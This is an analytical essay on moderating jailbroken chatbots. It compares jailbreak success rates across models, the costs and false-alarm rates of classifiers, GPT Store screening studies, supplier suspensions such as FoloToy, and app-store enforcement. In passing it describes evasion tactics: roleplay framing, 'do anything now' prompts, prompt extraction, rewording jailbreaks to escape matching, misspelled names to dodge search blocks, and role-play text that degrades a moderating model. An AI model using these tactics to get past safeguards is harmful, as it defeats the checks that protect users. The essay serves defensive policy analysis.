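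Under the OpenAI and Anthropic terms, most disputes between the developers and their customers go to arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so even if a developer has made a platform pay for harm caused by a jailbroken bot, the public may never find out. An injured person could use a company's usage policy as evidence, for instance to show that the company knew its model could write phishing emails, but the claim would have to rest on negligence, product liability or a statute.

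## What can the model developer see and stop?

A developer's contracts let it cut off a platform that hosts jailbroken bots, but it has to notice the bots first. The developer often receives the text of the jailbreak but usually can't tell who wrote it or who is reading the reply. Its tools range from refusals trained into the model, which apply to one message at a time, to suspending a customer, which stops every bot the customer runs on that model.

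### Refusals trained into the model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. This is the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. If a cloud reseller runs Claude in its own data centre, Anthropic may never see the messages, but the model should still refuse what Anthropic trained it to refuse. Trained refusals also add almost nothing to the cost of a message and don't require anyone to store or read conversations, but a jailbreak can defeat them.

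How easily users can get past a model's safeguards varies greatly between companies. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 to inform a Canadian debate about online safety law. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both through the companies' own websites and through the APIs used by platforms built on these models. It tested Meta AI only through its website, because Meta AI had no public API at the time.

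An attacking model opened each conversation with a harmless question. It then had up to 20 turns to steer the conversation towards one of ten harmful goals, such as encouraging an eating disorder or planning an attack. Another model scored the replies, and an attempt counted as successful only if a reply was both specific and convincing. Of 420 attempts, 145 succeeded.

| Chatbot | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded on the company's website |
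|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | About 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | 5% |

The API figures matter more for jailbroken bots, because a platform that adds no safeguards has only the protection the API provides. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been much harder for a bot creator to jailbreak than GPT-5.3 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

It is harder to tell how much protection the websites added. ChatGPT's website did better than its API, but it mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so its extra safeguards may not be the reason. The researchers also reached the APIs through OpenRouter, which can send a request to a third-party host instead of the developer. Meta AI's figure was low, but its filter blocked 87% of conversations, mostly at the harmless opening question, and it frequently locked the account for 24 hours. The audit didn't penalise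 wrongful refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would have come top.

The audit is also a poor guide to the most common kind of jailbroken bot. None of the ten goals involved sexual roleplay, and the researchers excluded child sexual abuse material because of its legal status. The attacks relied on persuasion during a conversation, not on instructions hidden in a system prompt.

Trained refusals are also inconsistent. In 27% of the test conditions, one attempt at a goal succeeded fully while another attempt at the same goal failed, so a user who is refused may only need to try again. Updates can also change which attacks work. When Google replaced one Gemini model with a newer one during the audit, the overall success rate changed little, from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks on the subject of self-harm fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those that produced bullying messages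 aimed at a child rose from 1 of 6 to all 6. The samples are small, but they suggest that an update could disable one jailbroken bot and make another work again.

### Filters on messages and replies

A developer can also run a classifier, an automated filter that scores messages and replies for banned content. The classifier can block what it flags or pass it on for a closer check. Companies differ in which filters they switch on for API customers. According to Steel and colleagues, Google runs a child-safety filter on the Gemini API, and Claude Fable 5 has an always-on filter that sends flagged requests to a safer model. OpenAI offers moderation as a separate service that customers must opt into, and a platform that makes its money from explicit bots has little reason to do so.

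Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage version that needs much less computation. First, a "probe" checks the numbers the model already computes while writing a reply for patterns that accompany harmful content. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate filter examines the exchange. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, about 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

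This system used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous filters. If those filters added about a quarter to the computing power needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, this system adds a little under 1%.

In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads the model's internal numbers needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic than a small separate filter. But only a company that runs the model can read those numbers. A wrapper platform receives only the finished text, so it has to pay for a separate filter to check it.

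The new system was also hard to beat. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness and no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. However, the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and few innocent users come close to asking how to make those. Allowing adult romance while blocking characters who are minors, or recognising an eating-disorder coach by its tone, is much harder, so a filter that had to do either would probably make more mistakes.

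When most messages are innocent, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose a platform sends a developer a million messages a day, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of these will flag 950 correctly. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, that adds 9,990 false alarms. Only about 9% of its flags would be correct, and reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 180 hours of work every day.

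If the same filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of innocent messages, the wrong flags would fall to about 500, and roughly two flags in three would be correct. But if only one message in 10,000 broke the rules, the filter would produce 95 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones. A filter can be very accurate on each message and still produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare.

Many off-the-shelf filters also miss a lot. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 real conversations in which a chatbot had gone wrong, wrote a corrected version of each, and ran both sets through ten moderation systems. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of the bad conversations and none of the corrected ones. Microsoft's Azure service flagged 33 bad conversations and one corrected one. LLM Guard, which combines several kinds of check, flagged 52 bad conversations but also 35 corrected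 ones.

General-purpose models did better when the researchers gave them a list of hazards to look for. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the bad conversations and 5 of the corrected ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 60 and 3. These models are more expensive to run on every message. They also had an advantage because the researchers had used the same list to label the conversations.

RealHarm doesn't test jailbroken bots. Over a third of the failures involved misinformation, which a content filter can't detect without knowing the facts, and only 15% involved deliberate abuse. The systems are also from 2025 or earlier. But one reason the filters missed conversations is relevant to roleplay bots. Most of the filters couldn't follow a whole conversation, and some of the problems emerged only over several messages. Similarly, when Cunningham and colleagues let a filter read each reply together with the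 message that prompted it, testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt.

### Monitoring accounts

A developer can also look for patterns in an account's activity over time. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and cartoons criticising US technology policy. OpenAI banned the accounts even though their users had hidden their locations with VPNs. A filter that checked each comment separately would probably have flagged few of them.

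OpenAI had an advantage in that case because each ChatGPT user has an account with OpenAI. If 1,000 phishing requests arrive through Poe's shared account, the developer can't tell whether they came from one person or many.

The platform can help by attaching an identifier to each message, such as a scrambled account number, which doesn't have to reveal a name. The developer can then tell the platform which account to investigate or suspend. But the developer depends on the platform to assign identifiers honestly, and a person who loses one account may be able to open another.

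For a published jailbroken bot, the identifier may also point to the wrong person, because it shows who is chatting with the bot rather than who wrote its system prompt. To stop the bot, the model developer would do better to group messages by system prompt and count how many its filter flags in each group. In the earlier example, the filter would flag about 950 of every 1,000 messages from a bot whose every message broke the rules, but only about 10 of every 1,000 from an innocent bot.

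In practice the difference would be smaller, because false alarms tend to cluster in particular bots. A harmless bot that plays a mother with young children might set off a child-safety filter all day. A creator can also reword the jailbreak so it no longer matches the developer's copy.

This kind of tracking requires the developer to keep records. Under a no-retention agreement, the developer promises a customer not to store its messages. A filter can still block a message as it passes through, but nobody can go back a week later to see what a bot has been doing. DuckDuckGo's arrangement with its suppliers is close to a no-retention agreement.

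Resellers and other middlemen can hide the messages, the customer's identity or both from the model developer. OpenAI has had trouble even establishing whether a company uses its models. In December 2025, it was investigating whether an AI toy maker was using its API, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

Developers could learn more when customers sign up. The US consumer group PIRG tested the sign-up process in March 2026 and found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, Futurism reported. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the companies' platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. OpenAI's new approval rule for intermediaries came later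 and may have changed what the company asks some customers. Customers can lie on a form, but those who do would find it harder to plead ignorance.

Even when monitoring works, someone has to decide how to respond. Steel and colleagues recount that OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT conversations of an 18-year-old who went on to kill eight people in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some wanted to refer it to the police. OpenAI's leadership decided that the account didn't meet the company's threshold for a "credible and imminent" threat. Chief executive Sam Altman later apologised, and OpenAI lowered the threshold. The reviewers would usually have had much less information if the conversations had been with a bot on a wrapper platform.

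### A warning: AI Dungeon

A developer that finds a problem can warn the customer before cutting it off. OpenAI did this in 2021 with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the startup Latitude. The game ran on GPT-3, and players could take a story almost anywhere. OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

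OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system had found players generating stories about sexual encounters with children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude, however, writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it was the one that approached OpenAI, after learning that players were publishing such stories. It says OpenAI then let it choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence that the game allowed. Latitude rushed out its own filter because it thought OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

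The filter also flagged innocent stories. Players complained that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. One player, whose character was a mother, told Vice that the game no longer let her mention her children in the story. Latitude also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake.

Some of the banned players hadn't written the offending text. Latitude had adapted GPT-3 using data that contained unsafe material, and it later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model contained such material too. So the game could produce a forbidden scene unprompted, and Latitude might then ban the player for it.

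The loss of privacy caused as much anger as the false alarms. To satisfy OpenAI, Latitude's staff had to review players' stories by hand, including private ones. Many of these stories were sexual. A player who had found a security flaw in the game analysed 188,000 adventures and found words suggesting explicit content in 31% of them.

In May 2021, about 100 excerpts from players' private stories appeared on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling data to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

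Players retaliated with bad reviews. The game's Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, according to Utah Business. The Discord server of NovelAI, a new rival that used an open-weight model, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days. Neither figure measures how many players left, but Utah Business also reported that some were cancelling their subscriptions and looking for an alternative.

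Techdirt reported that in August 2021 Latitude stopped reading private stories and agreed with OpenAI on an approach that would produce fewer incorrect flags. Latitude later switched to other companies as its main model suppliers. OpenAI's warning had changed how the game worked within weeks, but OpenAI lost most of its influence once Latitude no longer depended on its models.

### Suspensions: Delphi and FoloToy

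In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a startup whose platform lets customers create AI clones of people. Delphi had built a voice bot of Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, for a political group that supported him. The bot wasn't jailbroken, and it told people it was an AI. But OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

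OpenAI acted after a Washington Post article pointed out the rule, according to Spectrum News NY1 (2024). OpenAI accused the developer of knowingly breaking its policy. Delphi said it had made a mistake, apologised and banned political users from its own platform.

By then the bot had apparently stopped using ChatGPT. Matt Krisiloff, who helped start the political group, told the Post that after the newspaper's questions he had asked Delphi to switch to open-source technology. OpenAI could not have blocked the new version through its API, but Delphi disabled it in response to the suspension, presumably because it wanted to keep using OpenAI's models for other clones.

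In November 2025, OpenAI cut off the toy maker FoloToy, whose $99 teddy bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o by default. PIRG's testers found that the bear would explain sexual fetishes and say where to find knives and pills, though it gave some of the dangerous advice while running on a Mistral model. PIRG published its report on November 13. The next day OpenAI confirmed the cutoff, as Futurism reported, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys.

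The toys were back on sale before the end of the month, after what FoloToy called a "full week of rigorous review". In Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, a Futurism reporter describes finding two versions of GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for the bear. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had lifted the suspension. AFP reported in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

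Both reports could be accurate, since customers could choose between models. OpenAI may have restored FoloToy's account, or FoloToy may have reached GPT-5.1 through a reseller. In December, PIRG found that the bear no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to Ars Technica. The suspension, the bad publicity and the change of model could all have contributed to this improvement.

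In both cases OpenAI acted after outsiders had publicised the problem, and most jailbroken bots will never attract a popular newspaper story or a consumer report. Even a direct report may not be enough, since Lin and colleagues mention no response from OpenAI or Anthropic to their report.

Suspension is also a more credible threat against a small company than against a large platform. OpenAI would lose little by cutting off FoloToy. If it suspended Quora over one jailbroken bot, it would also stop every harmless bot on Poe that runs on GPT and lose the revenue from them.

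## What can the hosting platform see and stop?

A hosting platform usually has a bot's instructions, its creator's account and its chats in one place. If Anthropic notices bad replies from a bot on Poe, it can refuse to generate more of them or put pressure on Quora, which runs Poe. Quora can delete the bot, ban its creator and check what else that person has published.

Most of the platforms covered so far could read nearly everything, but there are exceptions. A Poe creator who runs a bot on a separate server can keep its instructions from Poe, and a site that hosts character cards can't see the chats people have with them in SillyTavern.

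### Checking the bot or checking the chats

Checking a bot once takes far less time than checking every conversation people have with it. The 376 popular adult-tagged bots that Li and colleagues examined on FlowGPT had about 26.4 million conversations in total. At five minutes each, a moderator could check all the bots in about 31 hours, while checking the conversations would take 2.2 million hours.

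*Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of such checks. Five minutes of a British moderator's time came to about $1.25 in wages. The paper's automated test, in which GPT-4o wrote requests to suit each bot and then judged the answers, cost $0.0125 per bot.

Larger sites have too many bots for people to review them all. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) uses opening lines from 2.1 million English-language bots created by around a million users. At five minutes per bot, Character.AI's 37 safety staff would need more than two years to review them, even if they did nothing else.

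| What the platform checks | Number | Automated check | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular adult-tagged FlowGPT bots | 376 | $4.70 | $470 |
| Conversations with those bots | 26.4 million | $331,000 | $33 million |
| English-language Character.AI bots | 2.1 million | $26,000 | $2.6 million |

These figures are rough. They are based on checking a conversation costing the same as testing a bot, though a long roleplay would cost more. The automated price also leaves out the cost of the bots' replies, which the researchers obtained through ChatGPT's website. At the automated price, a platform could retest all 376 FlowGPT bots daily for a year for about $1,700.

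### Reading the label and the instructions

The simplest review is a search for forbidden words. *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, a 2026 study of Character.AI's users, confirmed that the site ran a basic keyword filter when people created bots. The researchers still found a bot labeled a "pedophile" in its description, which they reported to the company. A longer word list would catch more such bots but also flag more innocent ones, as happened when Hou and colleagues counted words like "love" and "fight".

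The platform sometimes has little text to read. Character.AI, for example, requires only a name and a greeting, so a creator can leave the longer description and definition fields blank.

Screening descriptions with an AI model can catch violations that a word list misses. Shen, Shen and colleagues used this method in *GPTRACKER* to screen the GPT Store, where OpenAI is both model developer and hosting platform. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, they searched the store for the 10,000 most common English words, finding 755,297 GPTs in total. GPT-4o mini scored each one's name, description and suggested opening questions against 11 kinds of banned use. Two researchers then checked the 3,166 GPTs with high scores and kept the 2,051 that both considered violations.

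At $1.25 each, having people check those 3,166 would cost about $4,000, compared with about $944,000 for the whole store. The AI screening costs extra, but using it to narrow down the human checks is still a practical way to review a large store.

Those 2,051 GPTs were less than 0.3% of the total, and most were probably not jailbroken. Many gave betting tips or disguised AI-written text so that detectors would miss it. But at least one contained a "do anything now" jailbreak, and it answered a question about crossing borders illegally that plain GPT-4o refused.

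The true number of violations was certainly higher, because the screen missed about one in six in a sample that the researchers labelled by hand. The researchers also couldn't see the GPTs' instructions, though OpenAI could have included these in a screen of its own.

A misleading description is harder to deal with. Shen and colleagues found 446 GPTs that displayed links to websites that security companies considered malicious. One creator's 21 GPTs, on subjects like cryptocurrency and quantum computing, linked to a site that looked safe but redirected visitors to a suspected phishing page. A reviewer would have to follow the link as well as read the description to catch this.

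Harrison Dupré describes a similar problem on Character.AI, where Futurism found many bots devoted to suicide. Their profiles often claimed expertise in "suicide prevention", but the roleplays romanticised suicide. When a reporter said they wanted help from a human, one character replied as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line.

Some bots get forbidden material from outside the model. One GPT connected to a Japanese adult-video site and displayed its content inside ChatGPT. Training the model to refuse explicit requests wouldn't necessarily prevent this, so the platform also has to check which outside services a bot uses.

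### Testing what the bot does

A platform can learn more by talking to the bot. Rodriguez and colleagues searched the GPT Store for words like "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", and tested 782 of the GPTs they found. They sent each one five direct requests and counted a GPT as violating OpenAI's rules if any of its answers did.

By that standard, 58.7% of the GPTs tested failed. The rate was 98% for romantic GPTs, about two thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. These rates cover only GPTs that matched the search terms, not the whole store. At the time, OpenAI banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, so the 98% mostly reflects GPTs that broke the rules by doing what they advertised. OpenAI could have found them by searching the store for "girlfriend".

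Most of the violations had little to do with the creators' instructions. The researchers sent 688 of the sets of requests to plain GPT-4, and it got the same verdict as the custom GPT 93% of the time. The custom GPT broke the rules when plain GPT-4 didn't in only 34 cases. A student whose essay-writing GPT disappeared could usually have got the essay from ChatGPT.

A platform should care most about those 34 cases. Shen and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious bot and its underlying model the same forbidden questions. If the bot answers more of them than the model does, the bot's creator may have designed it to do so.

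In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, this time of whether a user could trick a GPT into misbehaving. They tried seven attacks on 14,904 GPTs drawn at random from a large collection. A request framed as roleplay worked on 96.5% of them and a request for a phishing email on 91.2%, but a "do anything now" prompt worked on only 6%.

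Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection, but they misleadingly use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably. A recipe assistant that a determined user can trick into writing a phishing email is exploitable, but it is not a jailbroken bot, and banning its creator would be unfair. Their result does show that a platform could remove every jailbroken bot and still host thousands that a user could jailbreak in one message.

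The two studies also seem to disagree about how much a creator's instructions matter. None of the eight plain OpenAI models that Ogundoyin and colleagues tested wrote the phishing email, which suggests that customisation weakened the safeguards considerably. Rodriguez and colleagues found that customisation usually made little difference. Their comparison is more convincing because they gave each GPT and a matching plain model the same tailored requests. But they asked directly, without trying to trick the model, so custom instructions may matter more when people use a jailbreak than when they ask plainly.

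### Edits, copies and new accounts

A bot can change after it passes review. Shen and colleagues saw creators update GPTs in large numbers after OpenAI released GPT-4o and new tools in May 2024. A creator could publish a harmless tutor, wait for approval and then add a jailbreak. A platform can prevent this by reviewing every edit before it goes live. It also needs to retest bots when it changes the model behind them, even if their creators have changed nothing.

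Other people can copy a bot too. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly 90% of the system prompts it targeted were easy to extract, and that plagiarism was common. So if a popular bot contains a working jailbreak, people can reuse it without knowing how to write one. The platform can search for copies of a prompt it has removed, at least until someone rewords it.

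Some creators barely disguise the replacement for a removed GPT. One published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", which disappeared around the end of July 2024, and then published "Vortex GPT" a few days later. Shen and colleagues found only five creators who replaced removed GPTs in this way, but they could recognise a returning creator only by account, so they would have missed anyone who came back under a new one.

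Bans are therefore most useful against prolific offenders who keep the same account. Such offenders were rare in the GPT Store, where 92% of the creators behind the misused GPTs had made only one. The most prolific creator published 97 in four hours, all meant to evade AI detectors. A limit on how many bots a new account can publish per day would have stopped most of those without anyone judging their content.

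### Search blocks and user reports

A platform can also make a bot harder to find by blocking certain search terms. This helps when people are browsing, but it doesn't stop them from following links shared on Reddit or Discord. Creators can get around the blocks with misspellings, other languages or names that only insiders recognise. For example, some of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues found used the name of an Indonesian gambling site.

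User reports depend on someone objecting to the bot. A person who wanted an explicit character or a hacking assistant has little reason to report one that works, and a person who receives a bot's phishing email will probably never know which bot wrote it.

Even a detailed report may achieve little. Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations they had found. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to submit a public form for each GPT, which the researchers considered impractical. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer available.

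Shen and colleagues had far more success. Of the 1,804 GPTs they reported on September 11, 2024, 1,316 were gone by September 25. It isn't clear why the results differed so much. These GPTs openly advertised misuse, and two people had checked each one, which may have made OpenAI's decisions easier.

OpenAI could evidently remove bots quickly once it had a convincing list. It could have made the list itself, because the researchers had used one of OpenAI's cheaper models to read public descriptions. Yet many of the GPTs had been in the store for months, despite OpenAI's automated and human reviews.

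### Judging the conversation

A review of the bot will miss some problems, so a platform can also run a filter on the chats. The platform has an advantage over an outside moderation service because it can give the filter the whole conversation, the bot's instructions and any earlier complaints. The filter still has to separate acceptable fiction from fiction that goes too far, which even people find difficult.

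Three researchers on the Rodriguez study independently labelled the same 30 exchanges. They agreed closely when the request was direct, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the request was disguised as fiction or roleplay, the score fell to 0.13, so the main study left disguised requests out. The study's automated judge did very well on direct requests, but that is little evidence of how it would handle fiction or roleplay. Human reviewers and an AI model also agreed only weakly about violence and insults on FlowGPT.

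More detailed rules don't completely solve the problem. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a study of chatbots that must follow several company rules at once, found that even strong annotators had trouble judging the replies. The estimated error rate also depended on which AI model did the judging.

A roleplay platform needs a filter that can follow its particular rules, which might let a villain threaten the hero but never let a child character flirt. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 20 AI models could make such distinctions in online comments.

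In the first part of the test, the models had to list every type of violation in a comment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 out of 1 when each violation counted equally, but only 0.54 when each category did, which gave rare categories as much weight as common ones. It was good at spotting insults but often missed violations such as discrimination against disabled people. A filter like this could flag a character for swearing and miss something much worse in the same message.

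In the second part, the researchers varied the rules, so that a shopping site banned all insults while a chat for esports fans allowed most of them. When GPT-4.1 flagged a violation, it was right 72% of the time under the shopping site's rules but only 51% of the time under the esports chat's. The researchers suspect that models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. If so, a model moderating a roleplay site would often wrongly flag what villains say.

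A jailbreak can also affect the filter. When Dong and colleagues added text telling the moderating model to play a role, one model's score across categories fell from 0.57 to 0.42. A jailbroken bot's instructions often contain this sort of text, so a platform that uses an AI model to review them has to make sure the model doesn't follow them.

The benchmark covers only comments, not long conversations, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Three AI models supplied most of the answers treated as correct, and people settled the hardest disagreements. Two of those three models were also among those tested, which may have inflated their scores.

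A platform may not need the most expensive model for every message. Dong and colleagues found that some mid-priced models did almost as well as the best ones. They also found that letting one model reason at length before answering made it seven times slower and less accurate at listing violations. A sensible platform might run a cheap filter on everything and save careful checks for bots that failed a test or attracted complaints.

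### Children on Character.AI

Character.AI shows what can happen when a platform with millions of users has weak controls. It once described itself as safe for people aged 13 and over. In 2025, researchers posed as children aged 12 to 15 and logged 669 harmful interactions, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots*. Nearly 300 involved sexual exploitation, such as adult characters pursuing romantic relationships with the supposed children. Other bots suggested drugs or violence, and many claimed to be real people.

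The researchers were looking for problems, so 669 doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager would have encountered them. But it shows that harmful conversations were easy to find, even for users who were supposed to be children.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its bots, and the ban took effect the following month. This went much further than another filter would, because it protects children from every bot, including those that seem harmless until the conversation turns romantic, and no one has to decide which bots are dangerous. But children also lose the harmless bots, and the ban works only as well as the age checks. A teenager may be able to use an adult's account, and a system that estimates age will sometimes mistake teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers.

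Age checks also do nothing for adults. A suicidal 30-year-old could still have met the character who discouraged calls to a crisis line.

### What a platform gains by not looking

An automated test costs about a cent per bot, so expense is a poor excuse for skipping it. Platforms may lose more by acting on the results, because removing a popular bot can drive away its users. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about relationships with AI, found frequent complaints when sites like Character.AI seemed to tighten their rules on sexual or violent roleplay. People commonly asked for alternatives or recommended sites with looser moderation. The posts don't show how many people actually left, but AI Dungeon's experience suggests that the risk of losing users is real.

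How much a platform would lose by removing bots that break the rules depends on its business. In the GPT Store, Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no relationship between a GPT's popularity and whether it broke the rules, so OpenAI could probably have removed the violating GPTs without losing much traffic. On FlowGPT, the malicious bots that Lin and colleagues identified had almost three times as many uses as ordinary ones. A site known mainly for uncensored characters might have little left if it removed every bot that violated a model developer's policy.

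Weak moderation can be expensive too. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after several families sued it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company is looking for a buyer and will close the platform if no one offers to keep it running, according to its statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

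Poor moderation alone may not explain Character.AI's bankruptcy, since the filing also describes AI entertainment as costly to develop. But the lawsuits and regulators gave the company a strong reason to change. A small site with no safety staff, no well-known investors and few assets has less to lose in a lawsuit, so it has less reason to spend even a small amount on testing.

A platform that tests its bots but leaves the bad ones online could be in a worse legal position than one that never tested them. Google's terms and the European safe harbour are both stricter with a platform that knows about a violation.

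## What can app stores, payment companies and web hosts do?

App stores, payment companies and web hosts can withdraw their services from a platform, but they normally can't delete an individual bot. Withdrawal affects the whole platform, including its harmless bots, so the threat of it is most useful for pushing the platform to moderate its own bots.

### Apple's rules

Two of the rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* can apply to a bot that a stranger has published. Rule 1.2, on user-generated content, requires an app's publisher (Apple's word is "developer") to filter objectionable material, respond promptly to reports, be able to block abusive users and publish contact details. Rule 4.7 covers chatbots and other software offered inside an app but not built into it. The publisher is "responsible for all such software" and must make sure the software follows Apple's rules and the law.

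A bot on Poe could fall under Apple's rule 1.2, which covers user-generated content, including what an app's "creators" make, or under rule 4.7, which lists chatbots by name. In April 2026, a platform with a working filter and a responsive complaints desk could argue that it had met rule 1.2 even if it missed a bad bot, but under rule 4.7 it was responsible for the bot itself.

Apple has since made rule 1.2 stricter. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes an addition from June that makes publishers responsible for removing content that breaks Apple's rules or their own. If Apple finds such content, it asks the publisher to delete it and submit a plan to improve. Apple may then remove the app until the publisher shows improvement. For serious or repeated violations, it can remove the app immediately and expel the publisher from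 its developer programme.

These rules cover what a bot does, not whether its instructions get around a model's safeguards. A mild romance character that needs a jailbreak to stay in role breaks OpenAI's policy but may not break Apple's rules. An explicit character on an open-weight model may break no model developer's policy, but Apple bans pornographic material, including "explicit descriptions", so text counts. As a small exception, apps for services that also run on the web may show "incidental" adult content if it is hidden by default and the user has switched it on through the website.

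Apple reviews an app before it goes on sale, but creators can add bots every day after that. Rule 4.7 partly makes up for this by requiring the publisher to provide an index with links to all the software in the app. Apple's reviewers could use such an index to test bots at random. If 1% of a platform's bots broke the rules, a reviewer who opened 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. A human check cost $1.25 per bot in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, so at that rate checking 300 would cost $375. Any large platform will have some bad bots, so finding one would prove little, but regular samples would show roughly how common they were and whether the platform was improving. The reviewers would still see only the bots' replies, not hidden instructions or other people's chats.

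Since November 16, 2026, Apple has also required publishers who update an app to declare whether it has a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content, according to *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, its page of notices for publishers. Apps with such a companion get a minimum age rating of 18+, and all publishers must answer by January 12, 2027. The notice doesn't say whether one romantic bot among thousands would make a general service like Poe adults-only.

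### Google's rules

Google Play's policy on AI-generated content makes publishers responsible for ensuring that their apps don't generate offensive material, whoever wrote the prompt. Its examples of violations match most of the jailbroken bots described earlier, and include malicious code, encouragement of self-harm and apps "primarily intended to be sexually gratifying". The policy applies to any app in which talking to an AI chatbot is a central feature.

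No publisher could fully comply with the policy as written, because users can get almost any model to produce something offensive with enough effort. Google therefore has wide discretion over which apps to punish. More practically, Google's *AI-Generated Content* also requires apps to let users report offensive content without leaving the app, and says publishers should use those reports to improve their filters. In-app reporting, like reporting to the platform itself, works poorly when the user wanted what the bot produced.

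Google's policy on AI-generated content doesn't cover apps that only host such content and can't create it. An app for browsing and downloading character cards might therefore be exempt, though Google's other content rules would still apply. Poe wouldn't be exempt because its bots generate replies inside the app.

### How well the stores enforce their rules

The best evidence about enforcement comes from "nudify" apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph look naked. Most are image editors, not chatbots, but they are a useful test because both app stores ban them and anyone can check whether one works.

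In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for terms such as "nudify" and "undress". It also tested apps from a list supplied by CNBC. The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. The group's report, *Broken Promises*, lists 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps.

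Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, although the Tech Transparency Project counted 27. Apple also warned other publishers that they risked removal. Google removed 31 apps.

*Dangerous by Design*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in April, tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms in each app store. About 40% of the apps could digitally undress women.

| Investigation | Store | Apps that could undress women | Apps removed after the report |
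|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Apple | 47 | 28 by Apple's count |
| January 2026 | Google Play | 55 | 31 |
| April 2026 | Apple | 18 of 46 tested | 15 |
| April 2026 | Google Play | 20 of 49 tested | 7 |

The two searches worked differently, so the fall between January and April doesn't show that the problem shrank. The April removals may also include apps that the group found through the stores' autocomplete suggestions, which aren't among the 18 and 20.

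The group doesn't say how many removed apps later returned. In April it found some of January's apps still on Google Play, but several had changed. DreamFace and RemakeFace no longer produced nudes but still put women in bikinis. The group considers this a breach of Google's rules, and its count of offending apps depends partly on that judgment. Reface's lawyer replied that Google had investigated the app after the January report and cleared it.

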